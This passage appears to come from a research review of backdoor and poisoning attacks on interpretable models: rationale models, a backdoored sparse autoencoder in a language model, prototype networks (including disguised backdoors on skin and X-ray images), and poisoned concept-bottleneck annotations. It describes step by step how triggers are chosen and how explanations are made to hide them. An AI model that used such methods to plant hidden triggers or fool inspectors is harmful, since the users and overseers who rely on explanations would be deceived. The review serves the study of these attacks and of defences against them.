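The attack succeeded 100% of the time in all four settings. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the clean model's, and overlap with human rationales stayed within 0.8 points, so the attack did not leave the trace that BadNets left on FEVER. A poisoning rate of 5% was enough for a strong attack on FEVER, while high rates damaged clean accuracy and the rationales.

Kong and colleagues also tested the attack on FEVER with random triggers in place of the searched ones. The ASR was 67.38% for word triggers and 89.12% for sentence triggers. Both figures are well above those for BadNets, so much of BadRNL's advantage seems to come from how it trains the model rather than from the trigger.

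The trigger's position also mattered. Word triggers succeeded 87.73% of the time at the beginning of the text and 88.61% at the end, compared with 100% beside the rationale. Sentence triggers succeeded 90.43% of the time at the beginning but only 47.98% at the end. Chen and colleagues had found a similar bias in a question-answering task. A misleading sentence at the start of the passage lowered one rationale model's F1 score from 77.1 to 40.9, while the same attack at the end lowered it only to 72.1.

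This attacker has far more power than someone who only supplies data. A data supplier could search for triggers using their own model, place them well and falsify the rationale annotations, but whoever trains the model controls the loss and the order of training. If the victim doesn't train on annotated rationales, falsifying them has no effect. The ablations don't show how well BadRNL would work with poisoned data alone.

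Training on human rationales may weaken the filter. Chen and colleagues found that it made their models select more of the true evidence but also more of the attack text. On MultiRC, the share of attack sentences selected rose from 35.8% to 58.7%. They had more success training the generator to leave out random Wikipedia sentences that they had inserted. This cut one model's loss of accuracy on FEVER from 5.2 points to 0.6. It might also help against poisoned data, though an attacker who runs the training would skip it.

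### Four defences

Kong and colleagues tested BadRNL against four defences:

- Adversarial training shows the model examples containing the attacker's own triggers, which a real defender wouldn't have.
- ONION uses a language model to find and delete words that make a text less fluent.
- Z-Score looks for words that go with one label suspiciously often in the training data, and reduces the model's reliance on them.
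- AttDef, the method of Li and colleagues, masks the words that contribute most to a prediction.

BadRNL's attack success rate never fell below 83%. On MultiRC it stayed above 91% under every defence, while the clean model's rate was at most 31%. This is better evidence of a planted backdoor than the undefended result, because the clean model was easily swayed when undefended. AttDef did surprisingly badly, lowering BadRNL's attack success rate by only 6 to 16 points, compared with an average of 80 points on ordinary BERT classifiers.

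With word triggers on FEVER, ONION raised the ASR of BadNets from 47.07% to 76.67%, and Z-Score raised it to 57.81%. These increases are hard to explain, because deleting odd words should not help an attacker whose trigger is an odd word. The ONION figures for BadNets and BadRNL, 76.67% and 96.67%, match 23/30 and 29/30, so they may come from a very small test sample.

### The trigger is on view

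BadRNL gets the trigger into the rationale, the part of the text the model shows to its user. One of Kong and colleagues' examples is a negative film review that begins "there 's no logic at work here". Adding the sentence "season doubling !" to the front makes the model classify the review as positive and highlight the added sentence. Anyone who read that rationale would probably object to both the nonsense and the classification.

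Kong and colleagues argue that their backdoored model remains interpretable, but their evidence is the quality of its rationales on clean texts. They didn't ask anyone to read its rationales on triggered texts. A reader might well miss a less clumsy trigger. Li and colleagues used the trigger sentence "I watched this 3D movie.", which would look normal in a film review but is a poor reason for calling the film good.

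A more careful attacker could keep the trigger out of the rationale. The generator reads the whole text, so it can detect the trigger and select other words. If a hostile review praises only the soundtrack, the generator could select that praise, and the predictor would then label the review "positive". The user would see real words from the review that support the label, with no sign of the trigger.

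This would exploit a known weakness of the design. *This Reads Like That* (2023) recounts Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that a generator may determine the answer itself and then pick words that lead the predictor to it, producing what they called "Trojan explanations". *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* found that a generator can create a false link between its selections and the labels even when the data are clean. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2022) disputes the idea that a rationale must be the explanation just because the classifier receives no other input.

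In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can add text at test time to change the displayed rationale without changing the prediction. Their experiments don't include a backdoor that uses the choice of rationale as a hidden signal, so the visibility of BadRNL's trigger can't be assumed to hold for rationale models in general.

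### Language models with readable parts

Researchers have also started to build interpretable parts into language models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extends concept bottleneck models from images to text classification and text generation. A brief search found no test of whether such a model resists a backdoor.

In the closest study, *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), the attacker attaches a concept layer to a model that describes images, then changes the concept activations during training to plant the backdoor. The finished model runs without the layer, so its users have no readable concepts to inspect.

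Weight-sparse transformers are language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the circuits behind simple behaviours are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret many of the remaining weights one at a time. The search found no backdoor tests on these models either, though such tests would be useful because a planted circuit might be small enough to see. The first study finds a circuit by removing everything that a chosen task doesn't need, so an inspector would have to know the trigger already to isolate a backdoor this way. In principle, an inspector could read the weights one by one without knowing the trigger.

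In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a sparse autoencoder, a readable component added to an ordinary language model. Its encoder turns the model's internal activations into a short list of active features, many of which people can interpret, and its decoder turns the list back into activations. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder only to study a model, but they can also insert it into the computation, so that the rest of the model works from the decoder's output. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues retrained only the decoder and left the language model and encoder unchanged, so any given activation still produced exactly the same list of features.

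Ahlers and colleagues first trained the decoder, without a trigger, to make the model add a harmless line that prints "Hello World" to the programs it wrote. Across the layers where they inserted the autoencoder, the median success rate was 88% to 92% for the three language models tested. In the backdoor version, the model was supposed to add the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. At one early layer of Gemma 3, it did both correctly on 98.6% of tasks. At most layers it was unreliable, with median rates of 9% to 14% for the three models. They trained only one decoder for each layer and version, so the best result may be partly luck.

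An inspector who looked only at the features would miss this attack, because it alters the step that acts on them. A linear classifier on top of a few named concepts is easier to check. The decoder's weights can also be inspected, but its output feeds into later layers of the language model, which nobody can read in the same way. Ahlers and colleagues suggest comparing the model's behaviour with and without the autoencoder and checking the file against a trusted copy, but they tested neither defence.

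## Attacks designed for prototype-based networks

A prototype-based network explains a prediction with pairs of pictures. Each pair shows a boxed part of the new image next to an example patch that the network scored as similar. The pair doesn't show which shared feature led to the score, so the viewer has to infer one, such as a red beak in both. The score may be based on a different feature, and the viewer can't check because the network's encoder is unreadable.

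### When the network and the viewer disagree

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) examined the assumption that makes these pictures useful, that a ProtoPNet scores two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. The assumption failed in both directions in networks trained to recognise 200 bird species.

To make the network match patches that look nothing alike, they started with a photograph that it classified correctly. They picked a prototype that it had matched sensibly, such as one bird's head to another's, and searched for faint noise that would move the match to a place of their choice. The search followed gradients to increase this quantity:

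(average similarity at the new place) − (average similarity at the old place)

No pixel could change by more than 8 steps out of 255. In one example, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the head. The photograph looked the same, and the network still named the right species.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works on 200 correctly classified images. They counted a success if they could move at least one of an image's five best-matched prototypes somewhere else. They succeeded on 99.5% of images with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Adversarial training, which adds similar noise to the training images, cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also cut accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

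That attack alters only the input. They also altered the training data to produce the opposite failure, in which the network scores patches as dissimilar even though they look alike to a person. They applied heavy JPEG compression to all images of 100 randomly chosen species and left images of the other 100 unchanged. All labels stayed correct. The compression is hard to see, and it could happen by accident when someone assembles a dataset from two sources.

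| Encoder | Accuracy with the same species compressed | Accuracy with no compression | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 35.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 36.0 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 31.5 |

The two test sets differ only in the 100 compressed species, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from them. If those species make up about half the test images, accuracy on them fell by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had learned to rely on the compression, but their explanations showed heads and wings. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression from a test image, the similarity scores dropped and other prototypes often ranked highest, though the image looked almost the same.

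Hoffmann and colleagues presented this as a hazard of ordinary data, and Baniecki and Biecek later called it data poisoning. It resembles a clean-label backdoor whose trigger covers the whole image, so no box could single it out. But Hoffmann and colleagues only removed the pattern from species that had it in training. They didn't try adding it to other species to change the answer, as an attacker would want to do. Compressing a random half of all training images largely fixed the problem, with accuracy between 74% and 78% on both test sets, but someone would have to suspect compression to try this.

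A small, visible mark can also escape notice. *This looks more like that* (2021) put a yellow square on every stop sign in a training set of road signs. The square resembled the Post-it trigger in *BadNets*, but the signs kept their correct labels. ProtoPNet's explanations were not enough to show how the network used the square. This is discouraging because the network took its stop-sign prototypes from images that contained the square.

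Part of the problem is how ProtoPNet draws its boxes. It computes similarities on a coarse grid near the end of the encoder, stretches the grid to the size of the image and draws a box around the highest tenth of the values. But each cell of the grid can depend on a much larger area of the image than the box covers. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023), Sacha, Jura and colleagues measured this by changing only pixels outside the box. In one example, this lowered the prototype's score by 75%. ProtoPNet was the most susceptible of four designs on most of their measures. They reduced the problem by training the network to produce the same similarity map from the boxed region alone as from the whole image, which made training about 40% slower.

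So a sticker in the corner of an image can change a match in the middle, and the box marking that match will still be in the middle. Showing only the most active prototypes can also mislead, because the decision may depend on less active ones too, as *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) points out.

### Replacing the prototypes with cars

Baniecki and Biecek directly attacked the example pictures used by ProtoViT, a successor to ProtoPNet with a vision transformer as its encoder. Each ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four small patches. The network scores a match by adding the cosine similarities of the paired patches, so a perfect match with four patches scores 4.

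ProtoViT keeps ProtoPNet's projection step, which replaces each learned prototype vector with the encoding of the nearest patch from the training images. The algorithm then freezes the prototypes and retrains the last layer. Projection guarantees that each prototype vector encodes the patch shown for it, but patches that look different may also have encodings close to that vector.

The attack repeats the projection with images that have nothing to do with the task:

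1. The attacker takes a trained bird classifier and runs photographs of cars through its encoder.
2. For each existing prototype, the attacker finds the car patches whose encoding is most similar to it.
3. The attacker overwrites the prototype with that encoding.
4. The attacker retrains the last layer to correct the errors that the substitution causes.

Baniecki and Biecek compared this with a cruder method. It assigns the car images to bird species at random and uses them in the ordinary projection step. They also tried the matching attack with photographs of 13 kinds of bird that the classifier had not been trained to recognise. The table gives accuracy on the original 200 bird species, averaged over five runs.

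| Encoder | Original prototypes | Other birds, matched | Cars, random | Cars, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

With the CaiT encoder, replacing every prototype with part of a car lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, to within 0.1 points of the published figure for the unaltered ProtoViT. The explanations, however, became absurd. The DeiT-Small version recognised the least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Another prototype paired black wings with black car doors. Many matches seemed to depend on colour, such as blue feathers with blue paintwork.

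This attack edits a trained model and is not a backdoor, since it has no trigger. The network still gives mostly correct answers. Anyone who looked through the prototypes would notice the cars, although Baniecki and Biecek think that small patches might hide the substitution. The version with other birds is more worrying because its prototypes look like the bird parts a user expects to see. Only someone who compared them with the training images would discover that they came from elsewhere.

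Baniecki and Biecek take the result as evidence that prototype-based networks are not intrinsically interpretable, and that people see sense in the pictures because they expect to. A milder interpretation is that the new vectors function much like the old ones, since the matching algorithm chooses the car patches closest to the old prototypes, and that the main change is in the pictures attached to them. The original network might then still have had a sensible prototype for black wings, but we can't tell from the pictures, because the network is nearly as accurate with a very different set. Even with the crude method, which assigned cars at random, the networks chose correctly among 200 species at least two thirds of the time, so the last layer can evidently use prototypes that mean very little to a person.

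### A backdoor in the scoring sheet

The substitution attack doesn't work on PIP-Net, another successor to ProtoPNet, because PIP-Net has no projection step. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, designed it partly in response to the gap that Hoffmann and colleagues had found. Its encoder divides an image into a grid of patches and gives each patch a set of probabilities, one for each prototype, that add up to 1. The presence score of a prototype is its highest probability anywhere in the image. The last layer works like a scoring sheet:

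score for class k = the sum over all prototypes d of p(d) × w(d, k)

Here p(d) is the presence score of prototype d and w(d, k) is its weight for class k. The weights are never negative, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class. Most weights are zero, and on a dataset of birds, explanations of the predicted class used four prototypes on average.

Training uses three losses. The classification loss penalises wrong answers. The alignment loss compares two altered versions of the same image, for example with different colours, and penalises the network when corresponding patches get different prototypes. For one pair of patches with prototype probabilities z′ and z″, it is −log(z′ · z″), which is zero only when both patches belong entirely to the same prototype. The network could minimise the alignment loss by assigning every patch to a single prototype, so the uniformity loss penalises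 prototypes that appear nowhere in a batch of images.

Baniecki and Biecek built their backdoor by repurposing these losses. They start with a trained PIP-Net, keep a frozen copy, and fine-tune the network on pairs of images. Each pair consists of a clean image with its true label and a copy with a small patch in one corner and the opposite label. Both of their tasks have two classes, so the trigger is meant to reverse the answer in either direction. Every training image has a triggered copy, so half of the images in fine-tuning are poisoned. The new loss has five terms, and the attacker chooses a weight for each.

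| Term | What it rewards | Weight, disguising | Weight, red herring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | True labels on clean images and opposite labels on triggered ones | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alignment, clean | Clean images keep the prototypes that the frozen copy gives them | 2 | 1 |
| Alignment, triggered | Triggered images get the prototypes that the frozen copy gives their clean versions | 4 | 0 |
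| Uniformity, clean | Clean images make use of all the prototypes | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Uniformity, triggered | Triggered images make use of all the prototypes | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The weight on triggered alignment matters most. Setting it to 4 produces what Baniecki and Biecek call a disguising attack, in which the network changes its prediction but keeps nearly the same explanation.

The disguise can't be perfect. The scoring sheet uses only the presence scores, so the trigger must change at least one of them to change the answer. The classification term therefore pushes the scores with and without the trigger apart, while the alignment term keeps them close, and training produces a compromise. The change needed may be small. Suppose a prototype for ragged edges has a weight of 5 for "malignant", and one for even colour has a weight of 4 for "benign".

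- In the clean image, the presence scores are 0.80 and 0.90. "Malignant" gets 5 × 0.80 = 4.0 and "benign" gets 4 × 0.90 = 3.6, so the answer is "malignant".
- With the trigger, the presence scores are 0.70 and 0.95. "Malignant" gets 3.5 and "benign" gets 3.8, so the answer is "benign".

The network finds the same two prototypes, and their boxes stay in the same places. The numbers change, but a doctor who sees only the triggered image has no clean version to compare it with. When the network was more confident in its original answer, shifts this small are not enough to change it. In one of Baniecki and Biecek's examples, the trigger made a single plausible new prototype appear, and that prototype accounted for most of the change.

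Setting the weight to 0 produces the red-herring attack, where the explanation can change along with the answer. No term in the loss explicitly rewards misleading evidence, but the same scoring sheet must also work for clean images, so the easiest way to make a malignant lesion score as benign is probably to activate the prototypes that normally indicate benign ones. The explanation then shows apparently good evidence for the wrong answer. No term penalizes the network for highlighting the trigger either, and Baniecki and Biecek didn't test what each term contributes to hiding it.

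Their attack has to falsify evidence for every class, because PIP-Net shows all of it. Earlier explanation-aware backdoors on ordinary networks controlled the explanation of only one class. With PIP-Net, a user who asks why the answer is *not* "malignant" can look at the evidence for that class, which might point to the trigger, so the alignment term covers the prototypes of all classes.

### Results on skin lesions and bone X-rays

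Baniecki and Biecek tested both attacks on medical images, to which people have already begun to apply PIP-Net. ISIC contains skin photographs, which they divided into benign moles and everything else, labelled "malignant". MURA contains bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. They used four trigger patches and placed one in a random corner of the image, which is harder for the network to learn than a single patch in a fixed place. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images whose prediction changed. Each figure is an average over three runs.

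| Dataset and encoder | Disguising: clean accuracy before → after | Disguising: ASR | Red herring: clean accuracy before → after | Red herring: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet-18 | 86.3% → 84.3% | 87.8% | 86.3% → 85.8% | 89.1% |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 87.3% → 82.5% | 81.6% | 87.0% → 85.8% | 90.5% |
| ISIC, ConvNeXt-T | 87.6% → 87.5% | 91.0% | 87.6% → 87.6% | 97.3% |
| MURA, ResNet-18 | 81.2% → 76.7% | 77.1% | 81.2% → 74.8% | 77.9% |
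| MURA, ResNet-50 | 82.2% → 76.9% | 74.6% | 82.2% → 79.5% | 84.5% |
| MURA, ConvNeXt-T | 82.6% → 80.2% | 83.6% | 82.6% → 82.2% | 95.8% |

The disguising attack, which keeps the old explanation, had the lower success rate in all six rows and lost more clean accuracy in five. The exception, ResNet-18 on MURA, varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 7.4 points) that it means little. With ResNet-50 on MURA, the disguised backdoor worked on 74.6% of images and reduced accuracy by about five points. A hospital that knew what accuracy to expect could notice that drop. Baniecki and Biecek set the weights by hand and expect that tuning would improve the results.

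ConvNeXt was by far the easiest encoder to attack. On ISIC, the disguised backdoor worked 91.0% of the time and the red herring 97.3%, with at most 0.1 points of lost accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek attribute this to ConvNeXt being easier to train in general. ConvNeXt also gives PIP-Net its most readable prototypes. Nauta and colleagues measured readability on bird images by checking whether the ten patches that best match a prototype all show the same body part. The average score was 0.92 for ConvNeXt and 0.63 for ResNet-50. The datasets are different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but encoders with more readable prototypes don't seem to be more resistant to backdoors.

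The trigger makes the model classify benign images as malignant and malignant images as benign. The published success rates combine these two errors, although missing a cancer is usually the worse one.

### How well the trigger stays hidden

To measure the disguise, Baniecki and Biecek calculated the alignment loss between the frozen copy and the backdoored network, with and without the trigger. The trigger increased this loss by an average factor of about 1.3 in the disguising attack and about 26 in the red-herring attack. In the red-herring attack, the factor ranged from about 4.5 for ResNet-18 to 88 for ConvNeXt, both on MURA.

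These figures confirm that the alignment weight has the effect the attacker intends. They are less informative about whether the explanations reveal the trigger, because an average over many images doesn't show how often a box landed on the patch in the corner. The figure for the red herring is even more ambiguous, because an explanation that highlights the trigger also differs greatly from the original.

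The evidence that the trigger stays hidden therefore comes from example images. In one, the boxes do not mark the trigger, and the network supports its new diagnosis with an ordinary-looking patch. In another, a triggered image gets several pieces of convincing evidence for the wrong class. But Baniecki and Biecek also show failures, in which the prediction stayed the same, the explanation highlighted the trigger, or both. They say that the attack failed only for a particular corner or for one of the four patches, and that the network would then highlight the trigger as a reason for the change.

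The study doesn't count these cases. That count is its most important missing number, because the attack is meant to get past someone who reads the explanation. An attacker who can choose would presumably avoid the weak corner and the weak patch. A user who sees even one box around a coloured patch in an empty corner has good reason to distrust the model.

PIP-Net's ability to decline to answer might also have helped. If an image contains no relevant prototypes, all its class scores should be close to zero, and the network can then abstain. Nauta and colleagues reported that a model trained on photographs of pets accepted only 0.9% of car images as pets. Baniecki and Biecek couldn't reproduce results of this kind. Their skin and bone models accepted about 65% of bird photographs as valid inputs and never declined to answer. A triggered image would be harder to reject than a bird, since it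 is a real image of a skin lesion or bone except for the trigger in one corner.

### Why the gallery of prototypes looks normal

Someone who wants to check the model before using it can look at all its prototypes. According to Nauta and colleagues, the set of prototypes "shows the entire reasoning of the model". But a PIP-Net prototype is one output of the encoder and has no picture of its own. The software illustrates it with the ten patches that activate it most strongly in some collection of images.

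If the collection contains no triggered images, the trigger can't appear among the ten patches, however strongly a prototype responds to it. Baniecki and Biecek displayed all 70 prototypes that a backdoored ConvNeXt model used for skin lesions, and none of the pictures contained a trigger. A buyer who tests the model's accuracy on clean images also won't see how it responds to the trigger.

The remedy would be to illustrate the prototypes with images that contain the trigger, but the inspector doesn't know what the trigger looks like. If the attacker only supplied poisoned data and the user trained the model, the user still has the triggered images, and a gallery drawn from the training set might include them. A prototype whose ten best patches were all the same coloured square would be easy to spot, and PIP-Net allows a user to switch off a prototype that looks wrong. Baniecki and Biecek's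 results don't test this, because their attacker trains the model and delivers it without the poisoned images. The stop-sign experiment gives some reason for doubt, since ProtoPNet's prototypes did come from marked images there and the explanations still weren't clear enough. A disguised backdoor also might not need a separate prototype for the trigger.

### What the attacker has to control

Baniecki and Biecek assume an attacker with full access to the data and the model. This fits a company that trains a model for a client or publishes one for download. Someone who only contributes images to a dataset could not produce this disguise, because it depends on the alignment terms, which only the person running the training can add to the loss.

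Without them, the attacker has only an ordinary backdoor. Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge that a user could detect this "naive" version by looking at the explanation, and they illustrate it with a skin lesion where one prototype highlights the trigger. So the explanations of a prototype-based network may offer some protection against an attacker who can only poison data. We don't know how much, because Baniecki and Biecek show an example of the naive attack but give no detection rate. The compression experiment also suggests that an attacker could get around this protection by using a pattern that covers the whole image.

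The study provides little evidence on whether PIP-Net is harder to backdoor than an opaque network. Baniecki and Biecek didn't put the same triggers into a plain ResNet or ConvNeXt, so the 74.6% and 97.3% figures have no baseline.

Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models instead for applications where security matters, arguing that a user can check a named concept against the image more easily than a highlighted patch. They based this advice on the models' design and didn't attack one themselves.

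## Attacks designed for concept bottleneck models, and a defence

Baniecki and Biecek recommended concept bottleneck models (CBMs) for secure applications in 2025, but Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already posted an attack on these models the previous October, in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*. They see the concept layer as a weak point because concept annotations contain many accidental errors, and an attacker can hide deliberate changes among them. Their attack targets the step that turns concepts into a label, whereas Baniecki and Biecek expected users to check whether the concepts match the image.

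### Poisoning the annotations

Each training example for a CBM consists of an image, a list of concept values (1 for present, 0 for absent) and a label. The attack, CAT, changes the concept values and the label but not the image. In the published version of the study, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can see the whole training set and alter a fraction of it, but doesn't control the training or the architecture. They point out that developers often take concept annotations from crowd workers or public checklists, which an attacker could tamper with.

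Suppose a bird model has six concepts: black wings, hooked bill, webbed feet, spotted breast, red eyes and a crest. The annotation for a photograph of a cormorant is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The attacker wants the model to predict "sparrow" and picks the spotted breast and red eyes as the trigger. The poisoned example has the same photograph, the concepts (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and the label "sparrow". If the attack works, the trained model predicts "sparrow" whenever both trigger concepts are present, whatever the other four are.

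CAT chooses the trigger as follows:

1. The attacker collects all training examples of the target class and an equal number of random examples from other classes.
2. The attacker fits a logistic regression that separates the two groups using the concepts alone.
3. The concepts with coefficients closest to zero, which say least about the target class, become the trigger.
4. The attacker sets all of them to the value that is rarer in the dataset. If most concept values are 0, the trigger consists of 1s.

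The idea is that a model hardly uses these concepts on clean inputs, so altering them attracts little attention.

An improved version, CAT+, builds the trigger one concept at a time. For every concept and each of its two possible values, it computes the score

Z = p(p − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the target class's share of the training set. The published definition of p is loose, but p is most naturally read as the target class's share of the examples in which the concept has that value. With 200 equally common species, p₀ is 0.5%. A value that raises the share to 1% scores about 0.01, and one that raises it to 2% about 0.06. The attacker picks the highest-scoring concept and value, sets the concept to that value in the data, and repeats the search until the trigger is large enough. Choosing 20 concepts took less than 30 seconds.

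CAT+ therefore reverses CAT's criterion and favours concept values that are already associated with the target class, so the trigger can build on what the model would learn anyway.

### Results with the trigger written in

A deployed CBM receives an image and computes the concepts itself, so an attacker can't normally set them. In their main tests, Lai and colleagues passed each test image through the encoder, overwrote the trigger concepts in its output with the attacker's values, and gave the altered list to the label predictor. The resulting attack success rate (ASR), which excludes images already in the target class, measures how well the label predictor responds to the trigger, not how often an attacker who can supply only an image would succeed.

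The experiments used two datasets. CUB has 200 bird species and 116 concepts, and the trigger used 20 of those concepts. AwA has 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts, and the trigger used 17. Without poisoning, the models were 80.70% accurate on CUB and 84.68% on AwA. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR. In the "random" column, the attacker picked the trigger concepts at random.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Random | CAT | CAT+ |
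|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2% | 79.22% / 0.36% | 80.39% / 24.36% | 80.26% / 77.65% |
| CUB | 5% | 76.86% / 1.27% | 78.22% / 35.90% | 78.82% / 87.51% |
| CUB | 10% | 73.13% / 5.78% | 75.03% / 59.28% | 75.53% / 93.01% |
| AwA | 2% | 80.42% / 1.58% | 83.00% / 31.43% | 82.87% / 25.32% |
| AwA | 5% | 77.88% / 2.76% | 80.87% / 50.03% | 80.62% / 45.37% |
| AwA | 10% | 72.54% / 8.96% | 76.13% / 64.80% | 76.99% / 65.32% |

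CAT+ reached a 93.01% attack success rate on the bird data, but clean accuracy fell by about five points. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the attack still succeeded 77.65% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. On the animal data, the greedy search brought no clear benefit over plain CAT.

The attack's success depends on which concepts the attacker picks. On CUB at a 10% poisoning rate, the ASR was 12.65% with the concepts that vary most across the training set and 76.45% with those that have the largest gradients for the target class.

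Random triggers fail almost completely, which is odd because at the highest poisoning rate hundreds of examples pair the trigger with the target label. This may be partly because the photographs are unchanged. A poisoned photograph of a cormorant looks like any other, so the encoder can predict the false concepts only by memorising the particular photographs. Lai and colleagues train the encoder and the label predictor together, so the predictor learns from the encoder's concepts, not directly from the annotations, and is exposed to the trigger only to the extent that the encoder has memorised it. A predictor trained directly on the annotated concepts would get the trigger as input in every poisoned example and might easily learn even a random one, but they didn't test this.

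Lai and colleagues also don't report how often the trigger makes an unpoisoned model predict the target class. Overwriting 20 concepts with values that point towards that class might be enough to do so. Poisoning does contribute, because the ASR of CAT+ on birds rose from 57.70% at a poisoning rate of 1% to 93.01% at 10%. But without a figure for the unpoisoned model, we can't tell how much of the 57.70% comes from the backdoor.

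The headline figure also comes from a favourable target. When Lai and colleagues tried 50 of the 200 species as targets, the ASR of CAT+ ranged from 0.03% to 95.11%, with an average of about 34%, compared with about 31% for CAT. The ASR of CAT+ was above 80% for three species and below 10% for 13. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can pick a vulnerable species, but one who needs a particular answer may well fail.

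This spread also weakens their suggestion that long, detailed concept lists make a model easier to attack. They base it on CUB being more vulnerable than AwA, but they compare only one target class from each dataset. The average over the 50 bird species is well below the 65.32% for the AwA class in that comparison, and below the 79.13% for the other animal class they tried.

Counting the training examples in each class would probably reveal the poisoning. CUB has about 59 photographs of each species. If half are used for training, a 10% poisoning rate adds roughly 590 examples to a species that should have about 30, and even a 1% rate triples that species' total. In AwA, where classes average about 373 training images, a 2% rate doubles the target class. Lai and colleagues also define a clean-label version, which alters only the concepts of examples already in the target class and so leaves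 the counts unchanged. This version could poison at most about 0.5% of the CUB data, and they concentrate on the version with false labels.

### From a photograph to the trigger

To use the backdoor in practice, an attacker needs an image that makes the encoder report the trigger concepts. Lai and colleagues trained a second network, Image2Trigger_c, to produce such images. It takes a photograph x and returns a slightly altered copy x′. Its training loss has two parts:

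L = L_concept + αL_sim

The first part measures how far the victim model's concepts for x′ are from the trigger, and the second measures how much x′ differs from x. The weight α balances the two.

They tested this on all the CUB test images with their strongest backdoor, the CAT+ model with 20 trigger concepts and a poisoning rate of 10%. The ASR fell from 93.01% to 53.29%. The altered images scored 0.92 on a standard structural similarity index, where identical images score 1. Lai and colleagues call the changes largely imperceptible, although they acknowledge in the caption to the example images that similarity is limited and still needs work.

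Training Image2Trigger_c requires more access than poisoning the data does. The first part of the loss depends on the victim model's concept predictions, so the attacker needs gradients from the finished model or a close copy. The attacker in the original scenario only alters annotations and doesn't choose the architecture.

An attacker with that much access might not need a backdoor. The same kind of network could learn to produce images in which an unpoisoned model detects the concepts of a sparrow, and the model would then predict "sparrow" from those concepts as usual. Researchers study this as a separate threat, in which the attacker alters the input at test time and leaves the training data unchanged. Sinha and colleagues (2023), cited by Baniecki and Biecek, examined how CBMs respond to such changes and proposed adversarial training as a defence. Lai and colleagues would have to run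 the image attack on a clean CBM to show what the backdoor adds, but they report no such test.

An attacker could more simply alter the poisoned photographs as well as their concept labels, for instance by adding a small sticker to each photograph. The encoder could then learn to predict the trigger concepts whenever the sticker appears, and the attacker would not need access to the finished model. Lai and colleagues leave every training image unchanged, so their results don't show how well this would work.

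However the attacker activates the trigger, the false concepts, such as the cormorant's spotted breast, appear in the explanation, and a user can check them against the photograph. With 20 trigger concepts, the list might contradict itself, for example by giving the bird two different bill shapes. But checking 116 concepts may be too much to expect of a user, and three experts and GPT-4V did poorly when Lai and colleagues asked them to identify poisoned concept lists.

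### Searching for a trigger in the wrong place

Lai and colleagues also tried an established detector, Neural Cleanse. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern of pixels that makes the model assign other images to that class. A backdoored class should have an unusually small pattern, because a small trigger is enough to make the model predict it. The detector compares each pattern's size with the median to compute an anomaly index, and flags classes whose index exceeds 2.

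Neural Cleanse missed a CAT backdoor planted in a bird model at a 10% poisoning rate. It gave the target class an anomaly index of 1.038, and the pattern it found for that class was slightly larger than the typical one. It instead flagged two harmless classes, with indices of 2.244 and 2.602.

This failure is unsurprising, because CAT never puts a pattern of pixels in the training images. Other methods might still find such a backdoor. For example, the same search could run on the concept layer, looking for the smallest set of concept changes that makes the model classify most birds as a given species. With 116 concepts, this search would be far smaller than one over all the pixels in an image. Lai and colleagues don't report trying it, and they didn't run Neural Cleanse on CAT+.

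### ConceptGuard

Because the attack relies on several concepts at once, one possible defence is to split the concepts up so that no classifier receives the whole trigger. *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a defence, called ConceptGuard.

1. The defender converts the name of each concept into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a standard text-encoding method.
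2. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the concepts into m groups with similar meanings. Every concept belongs to exactly one group.
3. The defender trains a separate CBM for each group. It has its own encoder and predicts the label from that group's concepts only.
4. For a new image, the m models vote, and ties go to the class that comes first in the numbering.

The vote lets ConceptGuard certify predictions against small triggers. Suppose there are nine groups, and for one photograph seven models vote "gull" and two vote "tern". A trigger with s concepts can affect at most s groups, and in the worst case every affected model switches its vote from "gull" to "tern". Two trigger concepts would then leave "gull" ahead five to four, while three would put "tern" ahead by the same margin. ConceptGuard therefore certifies this prediction against triggers of up to two concepts.

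In general, let N_y be the number of votes for the winning class y and N_l the number for another class l. An attack that reaches s models can lower N_y by s and raise N_l by s. The winner is safe if N_y − s is still at least N_l + s + t, where t is 1 if a tie between the two would go to l and 0 otherwise. Rearranging gives

s ≤ (N_y − N_l − t) / 2

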